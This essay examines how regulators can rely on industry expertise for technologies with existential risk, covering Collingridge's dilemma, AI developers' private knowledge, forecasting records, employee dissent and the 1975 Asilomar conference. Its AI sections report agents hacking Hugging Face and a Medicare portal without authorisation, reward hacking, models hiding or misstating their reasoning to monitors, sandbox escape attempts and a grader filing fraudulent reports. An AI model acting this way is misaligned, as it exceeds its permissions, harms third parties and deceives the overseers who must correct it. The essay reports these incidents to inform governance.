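# The role of industry expertise in governing technologies that pose existential risk

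## What does it mean for industry expertise to inform regulation?

Industry expertise is the knowledge that companies and their staff hold about how a technology works, how it fails and what would make it safer. Regulators of aircraft, medicines, chemicals and nuclear reactors have long relied on it, since the people who design a product usually understand it before anyone else does. Those people also have a financial interest in the rules, so regulators have come to use public comment periods, independent laboratories, inspections and, most importantly, records of past accidents to check what companies tell them.

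These habits work less well for a technology that poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition follows Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. They named engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate, as possible sources. The second half of the definition matters because extinction alone "does not cover all the cases of interest", as the philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. A collapse from which the survivors never recovered would also count, even though it left humans alive. Cremer and Kemp, two critics within the field, object that definitions built on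 lost value build in the ethics of a small group that does not represent most people, so even defining the risk involves a dispute about values.

### What changes when the worst error is fatal

Most regulation responds to damage that has already begun. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of environmental and safety rules, gives the example of cars, which were cleaned up only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. The article considers this approach a qualified success, provided the environment can absorb the damage without sudden collapse or irreversible loss. Existential risks do not meet that condition. Beckstead and Ord conclude that governments cannot manage them by trial and error and must prepare responses while the threat is still speculative. Regulators also lose their usual way of correcting for bad advice. If a company misjudges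 the safety of a brake, crashes will expose the mistake and the regulator will trust the company less next time, but an extinction-level error would leave no opportunity to adjust.

The harm would also fall on people who have no stake in the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the ordinary version of this problem. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, so the companies and research groups that develop it may have too little reason to prevent them. Insurance often corrects such a mismatch by putting a price on danger, but as Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, no insurer could pay out after human extinction. The people at risk also have little say. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what AI researchers agree on, notes that an estimated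 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI are largely absent from the conversation. Beckstead and Ord add that the costs of regulation fall on a few companies and agencies, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone, including future generations. Companies therefore have far more reason than almost anyone else to attend a hearing.

Regulators also lack a long historical record from which to estimate the risk of a new technology. For natural catastrophes, we can use such a record to set at least a rough limit on the risk. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, their chance of lasting this long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2000, or under 2%, so Beckstead and Ord infer that the true natural risk is probably lower. For a technology a few years old, regulators must instead rely on theory, small-scale tests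 and near misses, and much of that evidence comes from developers.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can steer a technology easily only while it knows little about the technology's harms. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his remark that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Many effects appear only after the technology is widely used and people have arranged their lives around it. By then factories, jobs and investors depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

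Industry expertise is involved in both halves of the dilemma. Early on, little is known about a technology, and its developers hold most of that knowledge. By the time outsiders know enough to check what developers say, the developers have become one of the interests that resist change. A regulator therefore relies on companies most when it is least able to judge their advice.

Collingridge's remedy, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, was to prefer choices that society can undo. He recommended keeping several technical options open, avoiding huge installations with long lead times, and looking for a low "control cost", his term for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. He also wanted to reduce the influence of experts. He thought that experts commissioned by large organisations tend to be too optimistic and too technical, and that some sides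 in a dispute have more funding for expertise than others. One of his examples was Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure.

Keeping decisions easy to reverse helps only up to a point with existential risk, because reversing a decision is no use after the fatal event. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the argument that with AI, unlike climate change, "we might only have one opportunity to get this right". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a milder form of the problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed.

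Regulators have done better since 1980 than the most pessimistic reading of Collingridge suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that they have coped well where a new technology does harm in a familiar way, as with a known pollutant, and where engineers could build precautions into equipment and routines, as in aviation and nuclear power. Regulators have struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI presents all three problems to a considerable degree.

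### Who the industry experts are

"Industry" covers people with different knowledge and interests. Executives know their company's plans, budgets and rivals, and speak for it in public, but they also tend to have the most to gain or lose. In January 2026, Dario Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Fortune (2026) reported it as a warning to humanity, but it was also a statement by the chief executive of Anthropic, a company that sells AI.

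Safety staff look for dangers in their company's products, so they often have the facts a regulator most needs, but their employer usually controls what they may publish. According to a Bloomberg Businessweek profile, senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged Amodei days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, concerned that without the right safeguards people could use the model to help create bioweapons. They sent the warning through the company's internal messaging system, and the public learned of it from a journalist.

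Rank-and-file researchers build the systems and know their own part of the work closely, though Beckstead and Ord caution that skill in building AI does not imply skill in forecasting its effects on society. These researchers sometimes act independently of their employers, through open letters and workplace organising. Industry-funded academics have the standing of a university affiliation and may be honest, but a sponsor can still influence which questions they study. Trade associations, such as the Frontier Model Forum for AI developers, present positions that their member companies can agree on, which may leave out whatever the members' own engineers dispute.

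### How they are heard

These people reach regulators and legislators by several routes:

- testimony, in which executives or researchers answer legislators' questions, usually in public
- written comments on draft rules, which anyone may file but which large companies have the staff to write at length
- advisory committees, which give selected experts a regular hearing
- standards bodies, where engineers, many of them from companies, write technical specifications that a law may later adopt
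- negotiated codes, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which spell out how companies can meet a legal duty
- staff exchanges, including secondments and hiring in both directions
- voluntary pledges, such as the safety frameworks that 12 AI companies published or updated in 2025
- lobbying and election spending.

The routes differ in how much information they carry and how easily it can be checked. Testimony and written comments leave a record that a rival or critic can contradict, while a private meeting may leave none. A campaign donation gives an official no information about the technology. Pledges can affect regulation more than they appear to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into legal requirements, so a framework that a company writes for itself may become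 the basis for a law.

An expert committee's conclusions depend a lot on who is invited. In 2009, about 20 leading AI researchers met under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to discuss the social effects of their field, and the group that considered long-term dangers was sceptical of them. Beckstead and Ord complain that the panel had no representatives of worried researchers and members of the public, and that it did not explain its scepticism.

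Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Public trust here means people's willingness to rely on a company or regulator whose work they cannot check. Social licence is continuing acceptance of an activity by the people it affects, beyond what the law requires. A regulator can avoid capture and still lose the public's trust if people believe the companies wrote the rules.

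### Three questions a regulator must settle

Whatever the route, industry may advise on what is true about the technology, what a rule would cost and achieve, or how much risk is acceptable. Companies often address all three in one submission, but their knowledge is much more useful on some than on others, as one case from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) illustrates.

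Developers have a large advantage in answering the factual question of whether a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. They know how their models performed in internal tests and what went wrong during development, and only they can provide a version with the safeguards switched off. Anthropic has used such a version in trials where participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon, some with the model and some with only basic internet resources.

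Outsiders can also do this work when they have the right access. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus. Half had AI models without the usual safety filters, and half had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that was not significant. But Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology problems done at a computer.

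The need for hands-on skill in laboratory work is probably only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, the original analysis had credited 56 AI-assisted participants with requesting the right materials, but only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A regulator who based a rule on the 2025 result would have been relying on outdated evidence within about a year. More recent evidence tends to come from the companies themselves. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an internal OpenAI test that uses 21 unpublished experimental results and that outsiders cannot easily repeat.

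Developers are also well placed to measure the cost of a safeguard, since it runs on their computers and their customers' traffic. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, smaller programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. *Exstill* (2026) reports that an early version cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's defences from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Anthropic puts the extra cost of the next generation at roughly 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the newer system refused only 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. A company could truthfully have told a regulator in 2025 that such screening was expensive, but the regulator would have been wrong to assume that the cost would stay the same.

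What the rule would achieve depends on whether would-be attackers switch to models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, how well the state enforces the rule, and how much harm an attack would do. Developers have no special knowledge of most of this, and intelligence services, economists and public health agencies may know more.

The remaining question is what chance of misuse society should tolerate. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing some product carried a one in a million chance of human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, before counting anyone not yet born. Engineers can help estimate the probability, but they cannot determine from engineering whether the product's benefits justify the risk, or who may accept it on behalf of everyone else. Political theorists disagree about who may do so.

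Technical tests often contain value judgements of this kind that are easy to miss. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon staff and outside specialists of whether a model helps novices plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The researchers had to decide who counts as a novice and how much help is "material", and they limited the study to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. On these definitions, the study confirmed material help only for radiological weapons. The definitions are explicit and the reasons for them respectable, but a lower casualty minimum or a looser definition of "material" might have changed the result.

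The choice of baseline can matter as much. The AI company Reflection ran a small trial of whether its Beam model gave a novice more help towards a bioweapon than Kimi K3, a rival's model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the result was not statistically significant and was only one input to the company's assessment. Still, the comparison measures added risk relative to a product already in circulation. If every developer reasoned this way, the total danger could rise in small steps without anyone deciding that the new level was acceptable.

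For now, companies make many of these decisions by default. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. The company blocked them voluntarily, as Gounder (2026) stresses in *Anthropic report*, and no law required it to do so.

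## What do developers know about the dangers, and how well do they judge them?

Anthropic could block those scientists because it could see what they were asking its model, which no government agency could see. This kind of information asymmetry, in which the regulated company knows relevant facts that the regulator does not, is large in frontier AI. But there is much weaker evidence that developers judge risk well than that they know things nobody else does.

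### What only developers can observe

The largest gap concerns unreleased models. Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) reported for the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

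Outsiders learn about unreleased models mostly from occasional feats. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. A regulator can infer from these results that a very strong model exists, but not whether it could help someone build a weapon or would evade its operators' controls. Tests on the public version would not settle that either.

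Developers also know how they trained a model, which affects how it is likely to fail. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. If the grading program misses cheating, the model is rewarded for it and learns to cheat more. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, thinks this may explain the most serious incident so far, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a related case, in which an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and the AI model grading its work did not consistently flag this as a problem. Someone who saw only the agent's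 finished answer would have had no reason to suspect a problem with its training.

OpenAI knew more because it could read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The agent wrote several passages questioning whether the download was ethical, then went ahead with it. This evidence is becoming less reliable, even for the companies. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning altogether or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

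The cost and failure rate of safeguards are also hard to measure from outside. Outsiders know that the computing cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell sharply between versions because the company published the figures. Anthropic also publishes some failure rates in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. According to the card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape from a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) adds Anthropic's explanation that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not finish its task without escaping. A regulator therefore cannot infer from this figure how often the model would try to escape in ordinary use, and only Anthropic has the records needed to estimate that.

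### Incidents that the companies found late

OpenAI began to publish cases of misbehaviour more systematically in September 2026, when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. Misalignment here means that a model ignored its instructions or did something its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted. By 16 October the company had described 19 incidents. Forlini found that most took place in May or June, but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four cases it added that week all dated from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September.

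The best-documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved data, some of it non-public. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

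The warning came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days, but it knew for at least 29 days before it told the Australian government. The government then took almost 36 hours to notice the message, which OpenAI had sent to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after it was sent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

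In this case OpenAI had the records but had not yet examined them, which doesn't fit the usual account of information asymmetry, in which the company knows the facts and the regulator does not. If an Australian official had asked at the end of June whether OpenAI's agents had broken into any government systems, the company might have honestly given a wrong answer. A duty to report known incidents would not have helped until OpenAI examined its records.

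The published cases are also a small sample selected by OpenAI, so a regulator cannot work out from these 19 cases how common each type of failure is or whether the rate is rising. In September, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. That total includes failed attempts, and some incidents came from exercises in which testers were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Extensive testing can also produce a large total even when failures are rare. A company that carried out a million test runs would record 10,000 incidents at a failure rate of 1%.

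People with access to the same facts also interpreted them differently. Mills found that some at OpenAI thought the Hugging Face hack was a one-off caused by unusual testing conditions, and expected later disclosures to be less severe. Other executives and safety researchers had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because the new models are so persistent that their designers would have to anticipate every route around a barrier. This disagreement was about the future, so better access to the records would not have resolved it by itself.

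### What researchers pay attention to

An engineer may understand every part of a system and still have thought little about what it could do to the world. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) investigates this through interviews with 15 researchers and technologists, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. They worked in companies, universities and civil society, and more than a third were at the top of their field. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered catastrophic risks, how well existing governance dealt with them and what might improve it.

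Nathan and Hyams call the most prominent attitude the "engineering mindset", a strong curiosity about how things work that tends to crowd out interest in rules and consequences. One AI researcher was happiest when "understanding and building stuff". Another, a senior figure, found policy "boring and distressing" and would have preferred not to think about it. These people treated an interest in governance as a personal preference that a scientist could reasonably lack, though they did not deny that governance mattered.

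Money reinforced the habit. Several interviewees said the strongest problem-solvers do technical work because it pays best, and one described people with technical skills leaving Washington for higher salaries in California. Interviewees who held firm views on policy tended to present themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues, and they often worried about a neighbouring field. For instance, a researcher familiar with the safety norms of DNA synthesis was "amazed" that protein design had none.

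The paper calls this pattern "Collingridge misalignment", after the dilemma about early control. The people with the most influence over a young technology often disregard that influence, while those who worry about the technology work in adjacent fields and cannot influence it. A regulator may therefore learn less about a system's dangers from the leading expert on how it works than from someone in an adjacent field who has thought about them more.

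Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. The study recruited participants partly through personal contacts and did not aim for a representative sample, and four fifths of the participants worked in the United States. It also notes that the interviewees who saw themselves as exceptions may have been wrong about their colleagues. The study is also old for AI, having been submitted in January 2021. One senior researcher said in an interview that only a "small minority" of the field took arguments about misaligned AI seriously. That claim would be hard to make about the leading AI companies in 2026, where chief scientists sign public statements on the subject.

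### How experts' forecasts have fared

The most direct comparison between subject experts and skilled forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate and existential risk in general, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. They made forecasts, debated them for several months and revised their numbers, but the debate changed few minds. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters.

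Nobody can score the tournament's forecasts about 2100 yet, but some of its shorter-range questions have been resolved. One was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Expertise seems to have helped a little, although both groups were far too sceptical. This does not show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction, since a person can be right that AI will advance quickly and wrong about how dangerous it will be. Many of the experts were academics or people who study catastrophe full-time, so the tournament is only indirect evidence about developers.

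Surveys of AI researchers come closer to capturing the views of the people who build the systems. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues (2018) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061, which Nathan and Hyams still cited as the expert view in 2022. But Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a closely related question: when machines could fully take over every occupation. The median answer was more than 70 years later. Answers that depend so heavily on wording are probably closer to quick guesses than settled judgements.

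In the same group's 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in its 2022 survey. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was asked.

In a more recent study, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts in 37 countries to judge 24 categories of AI risk over five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback from the others between rounds. TechTarget reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if current trends continue. Five categories stayed above 10% even with better mitigation, including weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous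 capabilities, and the concentration of power.

These numbers estimate the risk of catastrophe, which the study defined much more broadly than existential risk. An event counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic losses or comparable harm to society, and the costliest hurricanes have passed the financial threshold. A government would most want to know the chance of at least one catastrophe, but the panel judged each category separately, so its estimates don't determine that total. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they all tended to happen together, the total could be little more than 10%.

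In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as intended), wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track to" have one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes both remarks. The remark about the plan is stronger evidence, because Hubinger is among the people best placed to know whether Anthropic has one. His estimate of the risk is a judgement about unprecedented events, and there is no record of similar predictions to check it against.

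The record is clearer on the speed of progress, which experts have repeatedly underestimated, even when they work on the technology themselves. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years measuring what AI models can do, described the recent pace as "a shock" in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher with a decade in the field, wrote that progress had surprised her every few months however often she updated her predictions. A regulator who relies on developers' forecasts of when a dangerous ability will arrive should therefore plan for it to arrive earlier.

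### Biases in both directions

A regulator could apply a standard correction to developers' estimates of the danger only if those estimates consistently erred in the same direction. Several pressures lead developers to understate the danger. Employees often hold shares or options whose value could fall if the government delayed a product. They also become loyal to their colleagues and to a project they have worked on for years. People who find the work too dangerous are likely to leave or never apply, so the remaining staff will tend to be those who think it can go well.

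Rivalry gives developers another way to justify continuing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pressing ahead (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Developers who believe that a less careful competitor will build the same system anyway have a reason to see their own contribution as harmless or even protective. They may be right, but they also have a motive to believe it.

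Other pressures lead developers to overstate the danger, or at least the power of what they are building. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to make a career of it than people who think it is ordinary software. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company with safety as its purpose, and such a company will attract applicants who already take the risk seriously. It is also flattering to believe that one's work may decide the future of humanity. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that sceptics suspect a commercial motive, because talk of a threat to humanity makes a product seem all-powerful.

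The same financial stake can bias a developer's claims about danger in either direction. Shareholders may gain when the public believes a model is extremely capable, and lose when the public believes the company cannot control it. A developer might therefore exaggerate the power of AI in general, play down the faults of its own systems, and sincerely believe both claims. Nobody has measured how these pressures balance out, so a regulator has little basis for adjusting every industry estimate up or down by a fixed amount. It is more useful to ask what each speaker stands to gain from a given claim.

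### Employees who disagree with their employers

Staff who criticise their own companies are valuable to a regulator because they have seen the internal evidence and their employer has not edited what they say. But these critics vary, and some of what looks like dissent has the company's approval.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that this might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace such development deliberately. On 28 July, the statement had 1,134 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies.

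The letter was a warning from insiders, as press coverage presented it, but the signatories were hardly rebelling against their employers. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter and that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down at the time. Employees could sign without risking their careers, and executives may have had their own reasons to ask for government involvement. The letter is good evidence that many people at these companies, including their leaders, think that a slowdown may become necessary and that no company will slow down alone. It does not show what share of the workforce agrees, because it includes only those who signed.

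The personal comments beneath the statement go further than the agreed text. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, called the situation a "deadly race" and wrote that survival required coordination to slow it.

Coxon's resignation in September was a sharper break. He was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies, most recently on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees replied that they agreed.

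He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. He did still hold shares in OpenAI. Giving up a large sum is good evidence that he was sincere, and it makes his warning hard to dismiss as a marketing stunt. It is weaker evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

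Coxon's first-hand account was also milder than the headlines. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would in future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Stanciuc explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, and that he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. A regulator can learn from Coxon how the pressure feels from inside, and that models now routinely recognise when they are being tested, which he called "a daily fact" of the work. His view of who should decide is a political opinion, and his time at the companies gives it no special authority.

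The staff views that Mills reported in November are harder to assess because the sources were anonymous. These sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several felt that their leaders no longer understood how severe the risks were.

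Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, and two dozen sources cannot establish what thousands of employees think. But the companies' replies did not contradict the main points. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. When anonymous staff and official spokespeople describe much the same problem despite their different interests, a regulator has good reason to believe the problem exists. The claim about executives' motives lacks this corroboration, and only the companies' later decisions can test it.

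### Which claims deserve the most deference

Developers' most reliable claims are reports of specific past events, especially when logs exist and the report embarrasses the company. OpenAI disclosed in October that one of its automated graders had tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings. The company had little to gain from inventing this, and an inspector with access could confirm it. Measured failure rates are similarly credible if the company also states how it ran the test and how many times.

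Reassurances need more caution, even when they concern the past. In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would disclose more incidents but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). OpenAI also told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records. Both statements may well be true, but their reliability depends on how thoroughly the company searched, and OpenAI had overlooked the Medicare breach for weeks. A regulator should ask what the search covered and whether it would have detected what the company says did not happen.

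Developers can also make useful predictions about their own systems over the next few months, such as whether a planned safeguard will be ready in time. Their predictions become less useful as they concern events further in the future or topics further from engineering.

The specific figures in long-range extinction forecasts deserve the least deference. The gap between 0.4% and more than 10% is too wide, and the forecasters' track records are too short, for a regulator to base a rule on any one figure. But the disagreement may matter less for policy than its size suggests, because even the lowest estimate, the superforecasters' 0.4%, corresponds to an expected loss of about 32 million of the people now alive, which would give a government reason to act.

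## How well have scientists governed their own dangerous research?

Scientists have sometimes acted on their fears before any government did. The best-known case began in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA cut from one organism to DNA from another, creating recombinant DNA. The technique could lead to new medicines, but some biologists worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer. They paused some of their own experiments and agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. Researchers in nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI have since cited Asilomar as a model.

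### The 1974 moratorium

The first objection came from within the field. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds most of the country's biomedical research, during much of the controversy that followed.

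In 1973, biologists at a scientific meeting learned of an enzyme that made DNA from different sources much easier to join. They voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg, who chose a small group of fellow scientists. In July 1974, before anyone had come to harm, the group published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell.

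Berg and Singer, who both helped to organise Asilomar, write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Sundaram says more cautiously that researchers complied as far as it is possible to know. Earlier, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis had persuaded the agency to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement about the hazards, but Fredrickson reports that a number of them did not keep to it. The moratorium was probably easier to obey, since it lasted only about seven months and rival laboratories were all asked to stop at once.

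### Who attended Asilomar

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975, about 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Most came from universities and public laboratories, but a few worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric. Berg made the final decision on whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended, and a small panel of lawyers spoke on the third evening.

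Nobody attended on behalf of the public or the people who lived near the laboratories. Science for the People, an activist group whose members included molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking the conference to extend the moratorium until the public could take part. Participants received copies but did not formally discuss the letter at the conference.

Specialists in infectious disease were also scarce. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little. The scientists who could make recombinant bacteria were therefore judging whether such bacteria could survive in the gut and spread from person to person, a question that others understood better.

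The lawyers affected the outcome, although they had no part in drafting the statement. They warned the scientists about legal liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers drafted the statement overnight and put it to a vote just before lunch on the last day. Only four or five people voted against it. One was James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the call for a moratorium, but now wanted to lift the moratorium without such detailed restrictions. Another, Stanley Cohen, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

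### Matching precautions to the estimated hazard

The conference agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions were in proportion to the danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

| Level | Experiments covered | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
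| Low | New types of organism that were unlikely to be more harmful than the original | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of producing an organism that could cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

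The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, urged colleagues to design bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. Such a barrier multiplies the protection provided by walls and filters. If bacteria escape in one experiment in a thousand, and an escaped strain has a one in a million chance of surviving, the chance that an experiment leads to a surviving escape is one in a billion, provided the two failures are independent.

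The scientists assigned experiments to levels largely by educated guesswork. They put work with DNA from mammals and birds at the moderate level and most work with DNA from cold-blooded animals at the low level, because they thought the DNA of warm-blooded animals was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They also deferred some experiments, including those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. The statement acknowledged that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and recommended starting with stricter standards that scientists could change as they learned more.

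### From the scientists' agreement to government guidelines

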